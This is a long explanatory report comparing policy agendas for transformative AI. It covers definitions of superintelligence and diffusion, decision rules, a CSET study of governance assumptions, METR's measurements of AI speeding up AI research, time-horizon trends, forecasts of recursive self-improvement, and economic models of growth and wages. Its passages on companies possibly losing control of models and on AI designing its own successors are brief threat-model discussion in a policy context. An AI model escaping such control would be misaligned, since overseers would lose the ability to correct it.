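# Policy agendas for transformative AI and the premises they rest on

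## What these agendas are and how they are put together

Since 2025, AI companies, research institutes and academics have published policy agendas for artificial intelligence that might change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A policy agenda is a set of recommendations across several areas of government, such as taxation, unemployment benefits, safety testing and foreign policy, offered as a single response to one technology. The agendas contradict one another. Some authors expect change over decades and others within a few years. Some want governments to prepare and otherwise hold back, while others want an international deal to delay the most advanced systems. But each agenda is an argument from claims about the world to demands on governments, so a reader can examine its parts separately.

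### Four terms

In *Radical Optionality*, the legal scholars Winter and Bullock (2026) define *transformative AI* by its effects, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under this definition, the AI need not think like a person or outperform people at everything, and the change may be welcome or unwelcome.

*Superintelligence* means a system that outperforms the most capable humans at nearly all intellectual work. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, set a higher bar in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026). The technology news site The Decoder reported that the company means systems that outperform the smartest people even when those people have AI to help them. Under that definition, the bar rises whenever AI assistants improve. A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), often means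 a single system that can perform all economically valuable tasks.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the usual concept of superintelligence as incoherent. They emphasise *diffusion*, the social process through which more people and firms come to use a technology, sometimes only after firms reorganise and laws change. They distinguish it from invention, innovation and adoption, which people often confuse with it. Invention produces new AI methods, innovation turns those methods into products, and adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use a product. For example, a program that drafts medical notes is an innovation on the day it goes on sale, and it has diffused once most clinics have rearranged their working day around it.

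How much slow diffusion reduces the danger from AI depends on where that danger arises. Narayanan and Kapoor think that both benefits and risks come mainly from putting AI to use, so slow diffusion gives institutions time to adapt. *AI 2040* (2026), by the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, places much of the danger inside AI companies, where a handful of people might control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months. If that is right, slow adoption by hospitals and insurers would not protect anyone from this danger.

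The fourth term, *p(doom)*, is slang for a person's estimated probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly bad and permanent outcome. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither records of past cases, as insurers do for accidents, nor an exact model, as poker players do of the deck. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If an official multiplied p(doom) by the harm a catastrophe would cause, as an insurer does with accident rates, and one expert's figure was a hundred times another's, the choice of expert would settle the policy.

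Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raises a separate objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects treating AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern the technology. Any single estimate of the risk already includes assumptions about the choices that policy should influence. Several authors have therefore looked for recommendations that make sense whatever probability of disaster the reader has in mind. The AI Futures Project has not done this and still argues from the danger that AI "could easily get us all killed".

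### The parts of an agenda

A very small agenda might run: AI will replace many workers; we cannot say when; so build a benefit system that can expand quickly.

The claims about workers and timing are *premises*, statements about the world that the recommendation needs in order to follow. They are not enough on their own, because a government that could build the benefit system in a month could wait until the layoffs began. The argument also needs the premises that building the system takes longer than the warning will last and that displaced workers will not soon find other jobs. Winter and Bullock explicitly state their own version of the timing premise, that the institutions needed to govern transformative AI take years to build, and conclude that society cannot wait for the technology to arrive. Many authors leave such premises unstated, and the unstated ones are those worth looking for.

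The word "so" hides a *decision rule*, the principle that turns uncertain premises into a choice. Invented numbers make its work visible. Say the benefit system costs 2 units to build and would prevent 20 units of hardship if mass layoffs came. A government that maximises expected value builds it when the probability of layoffs, multiplied by 20, exceeds 2, which means any probability above 10 per cent. A government that minimises regret compares each choice with the best one it could have made in hindsight:

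| | Mass layoffs come | They never come |
|---|---|---|
| Regret if the government builds | 0 | 2 |
| Regret if it waits | 18 | 0 |

The worst regret from building is 2 and the worst from waiting is 18, so the government builds. This rule requires no probability, but it does depend on the costs. If the system cost 12 units, the worst regret would be 12 from building and 8 from waiting, and the same rule would favour delay.

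Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, applies a stricter rule than either. In *How I Approach AI Policy* (2025), he explains that he wants much higher confidence in a prediction before he recommends any policy with real costs, because regulation is hard to undo. Under this rule, uncertainty about timing counts against an expensive benefit system. He and the regret-minimiser could agree on every employment forecast and still recommend different policies, so better labour statistics would not resolve their disagreement.

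The last part of an agenda is its *conditions for changing course*, the events that would lead the author to recommend something else. Ball offers an unusually clear example. In 2024 he opposed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most capable models, because he thought models could not yet reflect, catch their own mistakes and backtrack well enough to make catastrophe a near-term concern. He publicly promised to change his position if they learned to. After OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, Ball experimented with it for some weeks and decided that it met his condition. A year later he supported the successor bill, SB 53.

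Most conditions are looser. Winter and Bullock write that preparation would be mostly redundant if AI progress levelled off, and would no longer be enough if transformative AI were imminent and dire risks to the public were appearing. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), would go beyond the rules he proposes once the strongest systems look less like aeroplanes and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. Officials could argue for months over whether these conditions had been met.

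The benefit in the example can depend on a measurable condition. Between April 2025 and May 2026, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, ran 26 tabletop games in which former officials, business leaders and policy experts worked through simulated crises caused by advanced AI. *Infinite Potential*, RAND's report on the games, recommends monitoring the labour market in real time and authorising emergency spending in advance, to start when job losses cross a set threshold. The games are evidence of what experienced people think they would need in such a crisis, but not that one is coming.

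### The main agendas

Seven agendas published between 2025 and September 2026 cover most of the range of opinion. Google DeepMind's appears in an essay and a longer paper, both titled *Economic Policy for AGI*. In the essay, the company's economists Jacobs and Imas (2026) weigh eleven policies, and the longer paper includes scores for twenty-four. Anthropic issued two documents alongside Amodei's June essay, a legislative proposal on testing the most capable models and a policy framework for job displacement. Amodei's second agenda, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), followed in September, and its November sequel outlines legislation to carry it out.

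| Agenda | Date | Central premise | Chief recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology* | 2025 | AI resembles earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, so its large effects will take decades | Reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm |
| OpenAI, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* | April 2026 | The world is moving toward superintelligence, and incremental policy changes will not be enough | Share the gains widely, for example through a public wealth fund |
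| Winter and Bullock, *Radical Optionality* | April 2026 | Transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years, and nobody knows what form it will take | Spend heavily on government's information, staff and legal powers now, and avoid overregulating meanwhile |
| Amodei, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with Anthropic's two frameworks | June 2026 | AI improves exponentially while legislation moves slowly, and serious risks have already arrived | Require outside testing of the most capable models and let government block dangerous releases |
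| Jacobs and Imas and Google DeepMind, *Economic Policy for AGI* | July 2026 | AGI could displace labour on a scale anywhere from mild to nearly total | Phase in "least regret" measures, anchored by a negative income tax (a payment to people whose earnings fall below a set level) |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A* | July 2026 | Companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within one to ten years and have no adequate plan for controlling it | Strike an international deal, including the US and China, to delay superintelligence and open up all AI research |
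| Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier* | September 2026 | AI now speeds up its own development, and safety work cannot keep pace | Slow the growth of capabilities, starting with independent evaluators inside each company |

Four of the seven agendas come from AI companies or the head of one. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reported that many readers of OpenAI's paper were asking how far to trust the company's words and motives, and that critics saw its ideas as a cover for "regulatory nihilism". A company that sells AI gains when people believe AI will change everything. That is a good reason to test its forecast against evidence it did not produce, though it does not make the forecast false. OpenAI's argument is also the least finished of the seven. The company called its ideas exploratory and invited others to choose among them through the democratic process,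 but left it to them to decide how to choose.

Amodei's two entries show how a recommendation can change with its premises. In June he wanted mandatory tests and thought it too early for anything harsher. Three months later he had concluded that AI was speeding up its own development, and he called for slower progress. People with opposite premises can also make the same recommendation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades of gradual change, while Winter and Bullock take seriously a transformation within ten years, but both pairs want more technical expertise in government.

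### Comparing proposals by what they assume

In November 2025, researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, developed a method for finding such overlaps. The lead author was Mina Narayanan, who is a different person from Arvind Narayanan. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) examines five American proposals from 2023 and 2024, all older than the agendas in the table: OpenAI's account of its own approach to extreme risks; *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a plan by three advocacy groups; a paper by 24 scholars on regulating the most capable models; California's SB 1047; and a framework by four US senators.

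For each proposal, the researchers asked why to govern, what to govern, who governs and how. To see whether the answers fit together, they asked whether the named body exists and has the skills to use the tool it receives, and whether the tool would serve the stated goal. They treated anything that must be true for the answer to be yes as an assumption. A proposal that relies on reports of AI accidents, for instance, assumes a consistent way of reporting them. The researchers called an assumption shared if at least two of the five proposals contained it.

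| Proposals that rely on it | Assumption |
|---|---|
| All five | Safety and risk-management standards are necessary; developers, users and government must share information; disclosures from companies are useful |
| Four | Government should do most of the overseeing and has the technical talent for it; independent auditors exist and have access; developers can turn general guidance into practice; identifying risks before they cause harm is effective |
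| Three | Frameworks for reporting AI incidents are necessary |
| Two or three, depending on the technique | It is effective to prevent theft of models, to watermark AI-made content, to trace harms to the AI system responsible, or to monitor who uses large amounts of computing power |
| One | Developers can shut a model down completely (SB 1047); companies best manage risks when they release a model (OpenAI) |

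The proposals agree most about standards, staff and information, and least about which techniques work. Assumptions they share can still be wrong. Mina Narayanan and colleagues note that auditors often lack independence and work to poorly written standards, and that few organisations had adopted incident-reporting frameworks. So four of the five proposals relied on an auditing profession that barely existed when the brief appeared. Assumptions about capacity can also become outdated. OpenAI's 2023 proposal assigned part of the work to the company's Superalignment team, which OpenAI later disbanded.

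The researchers conclude from this that policymakers can use assumptions to find out what a disagreement is about, and that sometimes it is about a question research could settle. Three proposals assume that companies can prevent the theft of their models, while the scholars and the advocacy groups do not address the issue, perhaps because they think it is unimportant or that a solution is far off. The researchers also conclude that apparent agreement deserves the same scrutiny. The scholars and the sponsors of SB 1047 both feared catastrophe, but only the scholars wanted government licences for powerful models, and only the bill would have required reports from companies that sell computing power.

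The other conclusion is that governments can act before the arguments are settled, by investing in what several proposals need. Funding secure channels between companies and officials would help all five without forcing a choice among them. The researchers also caution that if every plan relies on the same few auditors, a government that adopts several plans at once may overload them.

Mina Narayanan and colleagues did not examine when to govern, because the five proposals rarely discussed the order of steps. This omission matters for the agendas of 2025 and 2026, which disagree in large part about timing. In an appendix, the researchers sort assumptions into claims about facts, capacity, mechanisms and values. They observe that a claim that a mechanism works depends on a factual claim that the problem is real and pressing. Most of the assumptions they counted concern capacity and mechanisms,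 whereas Amodei's case for slowing down and Winter and Bullock's case for spending almost without limit on preparation depend much more on factual claims about the pace of AI.

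## How fast AI advances and how fast it spreads

The agendas disagree most sharply about speed, partly because Amodei focuses on how quickly the best models improve, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus on how quickly hospitals, firms and governments come to depend on them. Models could improve rapidly while daily life changes slowly, and a government would then have to work out which of the two each policy must keep up with.

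### The argument from scaling

Amodei's case in June 2026 starts from *scaling laws*, which predict how much a model's general ability improves as its developer uses more computing power. He says that more than a decade of evidence supports them. In four years, models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If the trend continues for another year or two, he expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", and he imagines 100 million of them working on weapons, intelligence and science. Congress can take several years to act, so if legislators start drafting only once such systems exist, the systems could be around for years before a law passes.

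The step from scaling laws to geniuses is the weakest. A scaling law relates computing power to performance on some test, but none gives the amount at which a model could run a laboratory or a ministry. The step also assumes that companies can keep buying more chips and electricity each year.

Amodei also explains why legislators should act now and not two years earlier, when the trend was already visible. In 2023 and 2024, he says, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a detailed law would probably have burdened companies with pointless requirements and missed the main dangers. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety rules, where requirements that matter little can take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. By June 2026 he thought the risks had become clear enough to regulate, chiefly because Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had shown how much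 damage AI could do to computer security. His case therefore depends on what lawmakers now know as well as on how fast AI advances.

### Why adoption might take decades

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI methods may improve suddenly. But they argue that there are separate limits on how fast methods can become products and how fast people adopt those products, and that large economic effects will come only after both steps.

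They had earlier reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these programs used decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers, the design behind modern chatbots. A major reason is that complicated models fail in ways that testers miss. Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it could use a doctor's diagnosis to make a prediction that was supposed to come before that diagnosis.

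Where mistakes do less harm, habits and organisation still slow the spread of new technology. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours involved it. Electricity took nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station to raise productivity noticeably, because factory owners gained little until they had rebuilt around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

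Narayanan and Kapoor argue that similar constraints slow product development. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. They needed over two decades because they could not safely put thousands of poorly performing cars on the road to collect that data. Much of the knowledge in firms is also unwritten, so models have no access to it, and new knowledge in medicine or economics often requires experiments on people.

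The paper presents this as a median expectation, without probabilities. It also claims that the expectation holds however fast AI methods improve, so faster improvement alone cannot refute it. A critic would have to show that adoption is fast, or that serious harm can occur without fast adoption.

### The reply from the forecasters

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, argues that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious ones. A hospital needs committees, contracts and training before it can install a sepsis tool, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT, and 76 per cent of doctors in one survey had used it for clinical decisions. Another survey found that use of AI among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. Because a chatbot takes instructions in ordinary language, as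 a human assistant does, people can fit it into their work without asking their employer.

These surveys count people who use AI but reveal little about how much they rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor had already found this weakness in the 40 per cent figure. The forecasters reply that hours of use are a poor measure too. They cite press reports, which the US government denied, that officials may have taken tariff rates from a chatbot, which would have needed only one session. Both sides' figures date from mid-2025 or earlier, before companies had the AI agents of 2026, which carry out long tasks by themselves.

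The stronger part of the reply is that the forecasters care mostly about adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. An AI company has expert staff, few regulators to satisfy and strong reasons to use its newest model immediately. If AI speeds up AI research there, the technology could advance enormously while hospitals are still training staff to use it. The forecasters expect this loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, though they concede that robots and factories face more obstacles.

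On limits to how fast AI can advance and spread, they observe that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They argue that self-driving cars took decades because current AI needs far more data than people do, and that future AI may need less. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. Needing less data also wouldn't remove some delays, such as the wait to see whether a drug harms patients after five years.

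The two sides also dispute what superintelligence means. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that nobody can rank minds on a single scale, and that people should ask how much power a technology gives. The forecasters reply with a joke from a 2017 paper that size is also hard to define when comparing a person with a long, thin snake, but a jumbo jet is still bigger than a person. They doubt that the definition matters much, and for policy they are probably right, because a regulator can test whether a model breaks into computer networks without deciding whether it is intelligent.

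Narayanan and Kapoor had already addressed self-improvement in their essay, observing that AI development now relies heavily on AI and predicting that automation would increase gradually, without a single moment of takeoff. The forecasters agree that there will be no sudden jump, but they compare the process to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep. The two sides still disagree about how steep the rise will be, and researchers have begun to measure it since that exchange.

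### Evidence from inside AI companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, spent 11 weeks in the second half of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published that November, uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that the score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. On this measure, the company made about two years' progress in one year.

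METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI assistance. If METR is right, AI companies now have another source of faster progress besides the scaling that Amodei relied on in June. METR also saw no major obstacle to further acceleration over the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times and had little confidence in that finding.

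The estimate is fragile. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic started the period behind its rivals, so some of its speed came from catching up. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano can explain much of the acceleration by increased spending and other inputs. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, employees estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR gave these estimates very little weight because a company does not speed up as much as its individual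 workers do.

Outsiders cannot check most of this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat reported in *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but said the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Legislators therefore have to trust METR on a fact that the case for urgency partly depends on.

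According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, an update from November 2026, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at the prices customers pay, which was 62 per cent more than in September. The Russian technology site ixbt.com adds, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), that by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once. The AI Futures Project was right that adoption inside an AI company need not take decades.

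The gain in speed looks smaller at OpenAI than at Anthropic, however. The ixbt.com article gives growth of 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of the Epoch index since August 2025. Epoch AI, the research group behind the index, estimates 14 points a year since late 2024, so OpenAI's figure is about 17 per cent higher. The researchers surveyed said that most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models still came from people, who were also still better at judging which ideas to test. One of them was not at all sure that this advantage would last.

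### How long a task AI can finish

METR also publishes the best-known measure of AI progress, the *time horizon*. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model several times and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50 per cent time horizon is the human time at which that chance is one half. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours, though the model usually finishes faster.

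METR first estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. Early in 2026, a revised set of tasks showed much faster growth, about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, a post on an online forum. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measure again on 20 November, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

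These figures make it possible to quantify the *pacing problem*, the tendency of law to change more slowly than the technology it governs. Dividing a law's delay by the doubling time gives the number of doublings before the law takes effect. With an 18-month delay and a 3.6-month doubling time, there are five doublings, or a 32-fold increase.

| Time horizon doubles every | Growth before an 18-month law starts | Growth before a 3-year law starts |
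|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 6 times | 35 times |
| 4 months | 23 times | 512 times |
| 3.6 months | 32 times | 1,024 times |

If the latest trend continued, a law that legislators began work on when models could finish a week-long task would take effect when models could finish a 32-week task. After three years, the task would be about 20 years long. Nobody has tested a model on tasks anywhere near that long, so the right-hand column mainly shows how quickly such extrapolation goes beyond the evidence.

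The forum author ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation tested. Even a 10 per cent error in a doubling time of 3.6 months, however, would put growth over 18 months between 23-fold and 47-fold. Estimates of individual models' time horizons are less certain. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 came with a range of 5 to 66 hours.

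A horizon 32 times as long also does not make a system 32 times as useful or as dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

The larger gap is between METR's tasks and ordinary work. For most of the measure's history, a computer could score every task. Few tasks carried a penalty for mistakes, and none required dealing with other people or agents. The professionals who supplied the human times knew as little about each project as a new employee would, so an experienced employee might finish much sooner. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin adds that METR timed a small and unrepresentative group of people, and concludes that we can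 learn almost nothing from the measure about whether AI will replace workers. His criticism weakens the claim that AI can do "a week's work" more than the estimated growth rate, because successive models take the same tests.

The November update included some tasks that depend on judgement, and the models did badly on them. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People also outperformed the models at grading philosophical arguments. Developers improve models by rewarding them for success, which is easy when a program can check a proof or run code and hard when nobody knows for months whether a research direction was good. Kapoor told reporters he was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks, and he welcomed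 the broader tests.

Naam compares the benchmark with records of real work. He calculates that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, roughly a thirtieth to a fortieth of the length estimated from test scores. He also finds that this task length grew far more slowly at OpenAI between June and October than expected from the trend.

At lower rates of success, OpenAI's figures show faster growth. In March its agents completed 23 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October they completed 35 per cent of tasks that would take four to eight hours. The agents succeeded more often on tasks twice as long, so their horizon at that level of success had more than doubled in seven months. The company cautions that staff may have given agents different kinds of work as the agents improved. Still, doubling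 in seven months is roughly the slowest rate in the table, and even at that rate, systems could handle tasks six times as long by the end of the 18 months a law takes.

How much rapid AI progress harms a law depends on how legislators write it. A statute that lists forbidden abilities, or sets a fixed threshold for which models count as powerful, will go out of date quickly. A duty to test every new model for certain dangers will last longer, although the tests will need replacing as models improve. By May 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy to reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

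### Forecasts of when powerful AI arrives

Forecasters have changed their predicted dates as this evidence came in. After METR's report on Anthropic, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation put full *recursive self-improvement* (RSI), in which AI designs its own successors without human help, perhaps less than a year away.

| Forecast | Event | Date |
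|---|---|---|
| thezvi, November 2026 | Full recursive self-improvement | Possibly within a year |
| Amodei, June 2026 | "A country of geniuses in a datacenter" | One or two years, if scaling continues |
| *METR Time Horizons*, early 2026 | AGI | Median of three years |
| AI Futures Project, 2025 | Self-improvement loop | Two to ten years |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus, quoted by Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | AI equals people on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science | 95 per cent likely by 2040 |

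The dates are hard to compare because they refer to different events. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the Metaculus question defines parity so narrowly that the answer reveals little about AI's effects. They give no date themselves. The AI Futures Project infers from their historical comparisons that they have 50 to 100 years in mind, but says this is a guess.

Recent forecasts have been wrong in both directions. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, according to thezvi, and METR's central estimate for Anthropic was about 2. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but it had not slowed by November. On the other hand, Naam calculates that *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's first scenario, overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI could handle by a factor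 of more than 100. Forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on tests and overestimate how well it transfers to work.

### If capability is fast and diffusion slow

If both sides are largely right, models will keep improving quickly while most organisations change slowly. Recommendations about the strongest models would hardly change, because a company can lose control of a model, or let a spy steal it, before any customer has used it. Outside testing, strong security at AI companies and Amodei's proposal to place evaluators inside them therefore cannot wait for adoption.

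Slow diffusion may increase the danger from hackers. One criminal with a capable model can attack thousands of organisations, each of which has to update its own software. Narayanan and Kapoor count on slow diffusion to give institutions time to adapt, but defences have to spread through the same slow institutions. Their preferred policy, resilience, would then need to start early.

If AI takes decades to reach most workplaces, a government could put off costly economic programmes for longer while it tracks AI's effects and prepares emergency payments. It would need better data than either side had in 2025 on how many hours people use AI and which decisions they hand over to it, because user counts measure neither.

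Amodei's proposals for medicine would become more important, because approval will become the bottleneck if AI finds good drugs quickly. He says a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the regulatory process in the United States or Europe, and he wants regulators to decide now what evidence would allow AI simulations to replace some tests on animals and patients. Epic's sepsis tool is a reason to demand evidence from real hospitals before accepting a simulation, but regulators can set that standard before anyone applies.

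The case for denying advanced chips to rival countries would weaken somewhat if armies were slow to put AI to use. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. The comparison depends on armies turning better models into better weapons and tactics almost as quickly as companies build the models. The AI Futures Project notes that the US Defense Department signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor would call that adoption, but an army that has bought AI may still need years to reorganise around it, as factory owners did with electric motors.

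## What AI is assumed to do to growth, jobs and incomes

However quickly AI spreads, its effect on pay depends on which work people can still do better or more cheaply than machines. Earlier machines took over some tasks and left people with others, which often became more valuable. A *general substitute for labour* would replace people in most tasks, including the new ones that displaced workers would otherwise move to.

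Anthropic (2026) builds its framework on job displacement around the possibility that AI, if it keeps improving, becomes such a substitute. The company expects that governments would then find it harder to share the gains than to produce them. Amodei gives the reasoning in his June essay. Governments normally treat growth as fragile, so they hesitate over any tax or benefit that might reduce it. But AI that did most mental work far better than people could speed up science and business, and then help to build its own successors. The same abilities would let it replace workers more broadly and quickly than earlier technologies did. He fears an economy stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality".

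Weekly Digest's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a reader's notes on Amodei's January essay of the same name, quotes him as saying that half of entry-level white-collar jobs might disappear within one to five years, in an economy growing 10 to 20 per cent a year. Over a decade, output would grow to 2.6 times its initial level at 10 per cent a year and 6.2 times at 20 per cent.

AI could bring fast growth while people's labour stays in demand, or it could destroy that demand while adding little growth. It could also displace people for only a few years. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labour market settles, from a lasting fall in the demand for human work, and warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could do harm if the fall proved lasting. It cites one economic model in which growth is modest and another in which wages collapse.

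### From cost savings to national income

The modest figure comes from Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), first circulated in 2024. He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu predicts that AI will raise *total factor productivity*, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital, by 0.66 per cent over ten years. AI could in principle help with about a fifth of the work in the US economy, but he assumes that within ten years firms will find it profitable to use AI for only 23 per cent of that fifth, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. Experiments with early AI assistants suggested a saving of about 27 per cent on labour. Tasks also need equipment and buildings, so he reduces this to 14.4 per cent of total cost. Multiplying 4.6 per cent by 14.4 per cent gives the predicted 0.66 per cent.

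A family that spends 5 per cent of its income on heating and halves the bill saves 2.5 per cent of its income. Hulten's theorem, a standard result in economics, applies the same multiplication to a whole economy.

Acemoglu suspected that even his own estimate was too high. The experiments covered tasks on which success is easy to measure, and he expected smaller savings on tasks where the right decision depends on context and nobody can score it. Allowing for such tasks cut the estimate from 0.71 per cent to less than 0.55 per cent in the April 2024 draft. METR's results from 2026 give his expectation some support, since models did well on tasks a computer could check and badly on designing new tests.

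Others thought Acemoglu's estimate far too low. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, pointed out that 0.71 per cent over ten years is about 0.07 per cent a year, and called a gain of 0.71 points *each year* plausible. Acemoglu's savings figure is also dated, because the experiments behind it used AI from 2023 or earlier, long before agents that work alone for hours.

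More optimistic assumptions about AI produce larger gains in the formula. If AI affected half of all tasks and halved their cost, the gain would be 50 per cent of 50 per cent, or 25 per cent over ten years. That is about 2.3 per cent a year, a large boost for a rich country but far below Amodei's 10 to 20 per cent.

The formula is unreliable for changes this large because it holds each task's share of spending fixed as costs fall. Whether a task's share rises or falls depends on how easily the economy can substitute cheaper tasks for more expensive ones. The table compares the formula with an exact calculation under three assumptions.

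| Assumption | Gain if AI cuts 14.4% from the cost of 4.6% of tasks | Gain if AI cuts 50% from the cost of 50% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's formula | 0.66% | 25% |
| The economy needs all tasks in fixed proportions | 0.67% | 33% |
| Each task keeps its share of spending | 0.72% | 41% |
| Cheap tasks easily replace expensive ones | 0.77% | 50% |

For the small change, the assumption about how easily tasks replace one another alters the estimated gain by a tenth of a percentage point. For the large one, the estimates range from a third to a half, and the formula's estimate is lower than all of them. If the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions, the half of tasks that became cheaper shrinks to a third of spending, so halving their cost again would bring a smaller gain than the first halving. If cheap tasks easily replace expensive ones, that half grows to two thirds of spending,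 and another halving would bring a larger gain. If AI did everything at no cost, the formula would predict a gain of only 100 per cent.

"The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" leaves out new products and faster science, the main reasons Amodei expects rapid growth. Its estimate that AI will raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years is therefore fair for modest tools that firms use in a twentieth of the economy, but it has almost no bearing on whether AI could replace most workers.

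### Why wages could rise and then collapse

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the case that Acemoglu's formula cannot handle. They divide all work into very small tasks that differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a column of figures needs little, and walking over rough ground needs a lot. People can do all the tasks, and machines can do more of them as computers improve. The tasks also depend on one another, as cooking and serving do in a restaurant, so doing more of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

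Automation then pushes wages both up and down. As machines take over tasks, output rises, and the remaining human work becomes more valuable because it limits how much can be produced. But the whole workforce also crowds into fewer tasks, which lowers what each worker adds. The table applies Korinek and Suh's equations to an economy with ten times as much capital as labour and tasks that substitute very poorly for one another. Output and wages both start at 1.

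| Share of tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 83% | 8.6 | 6.7 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

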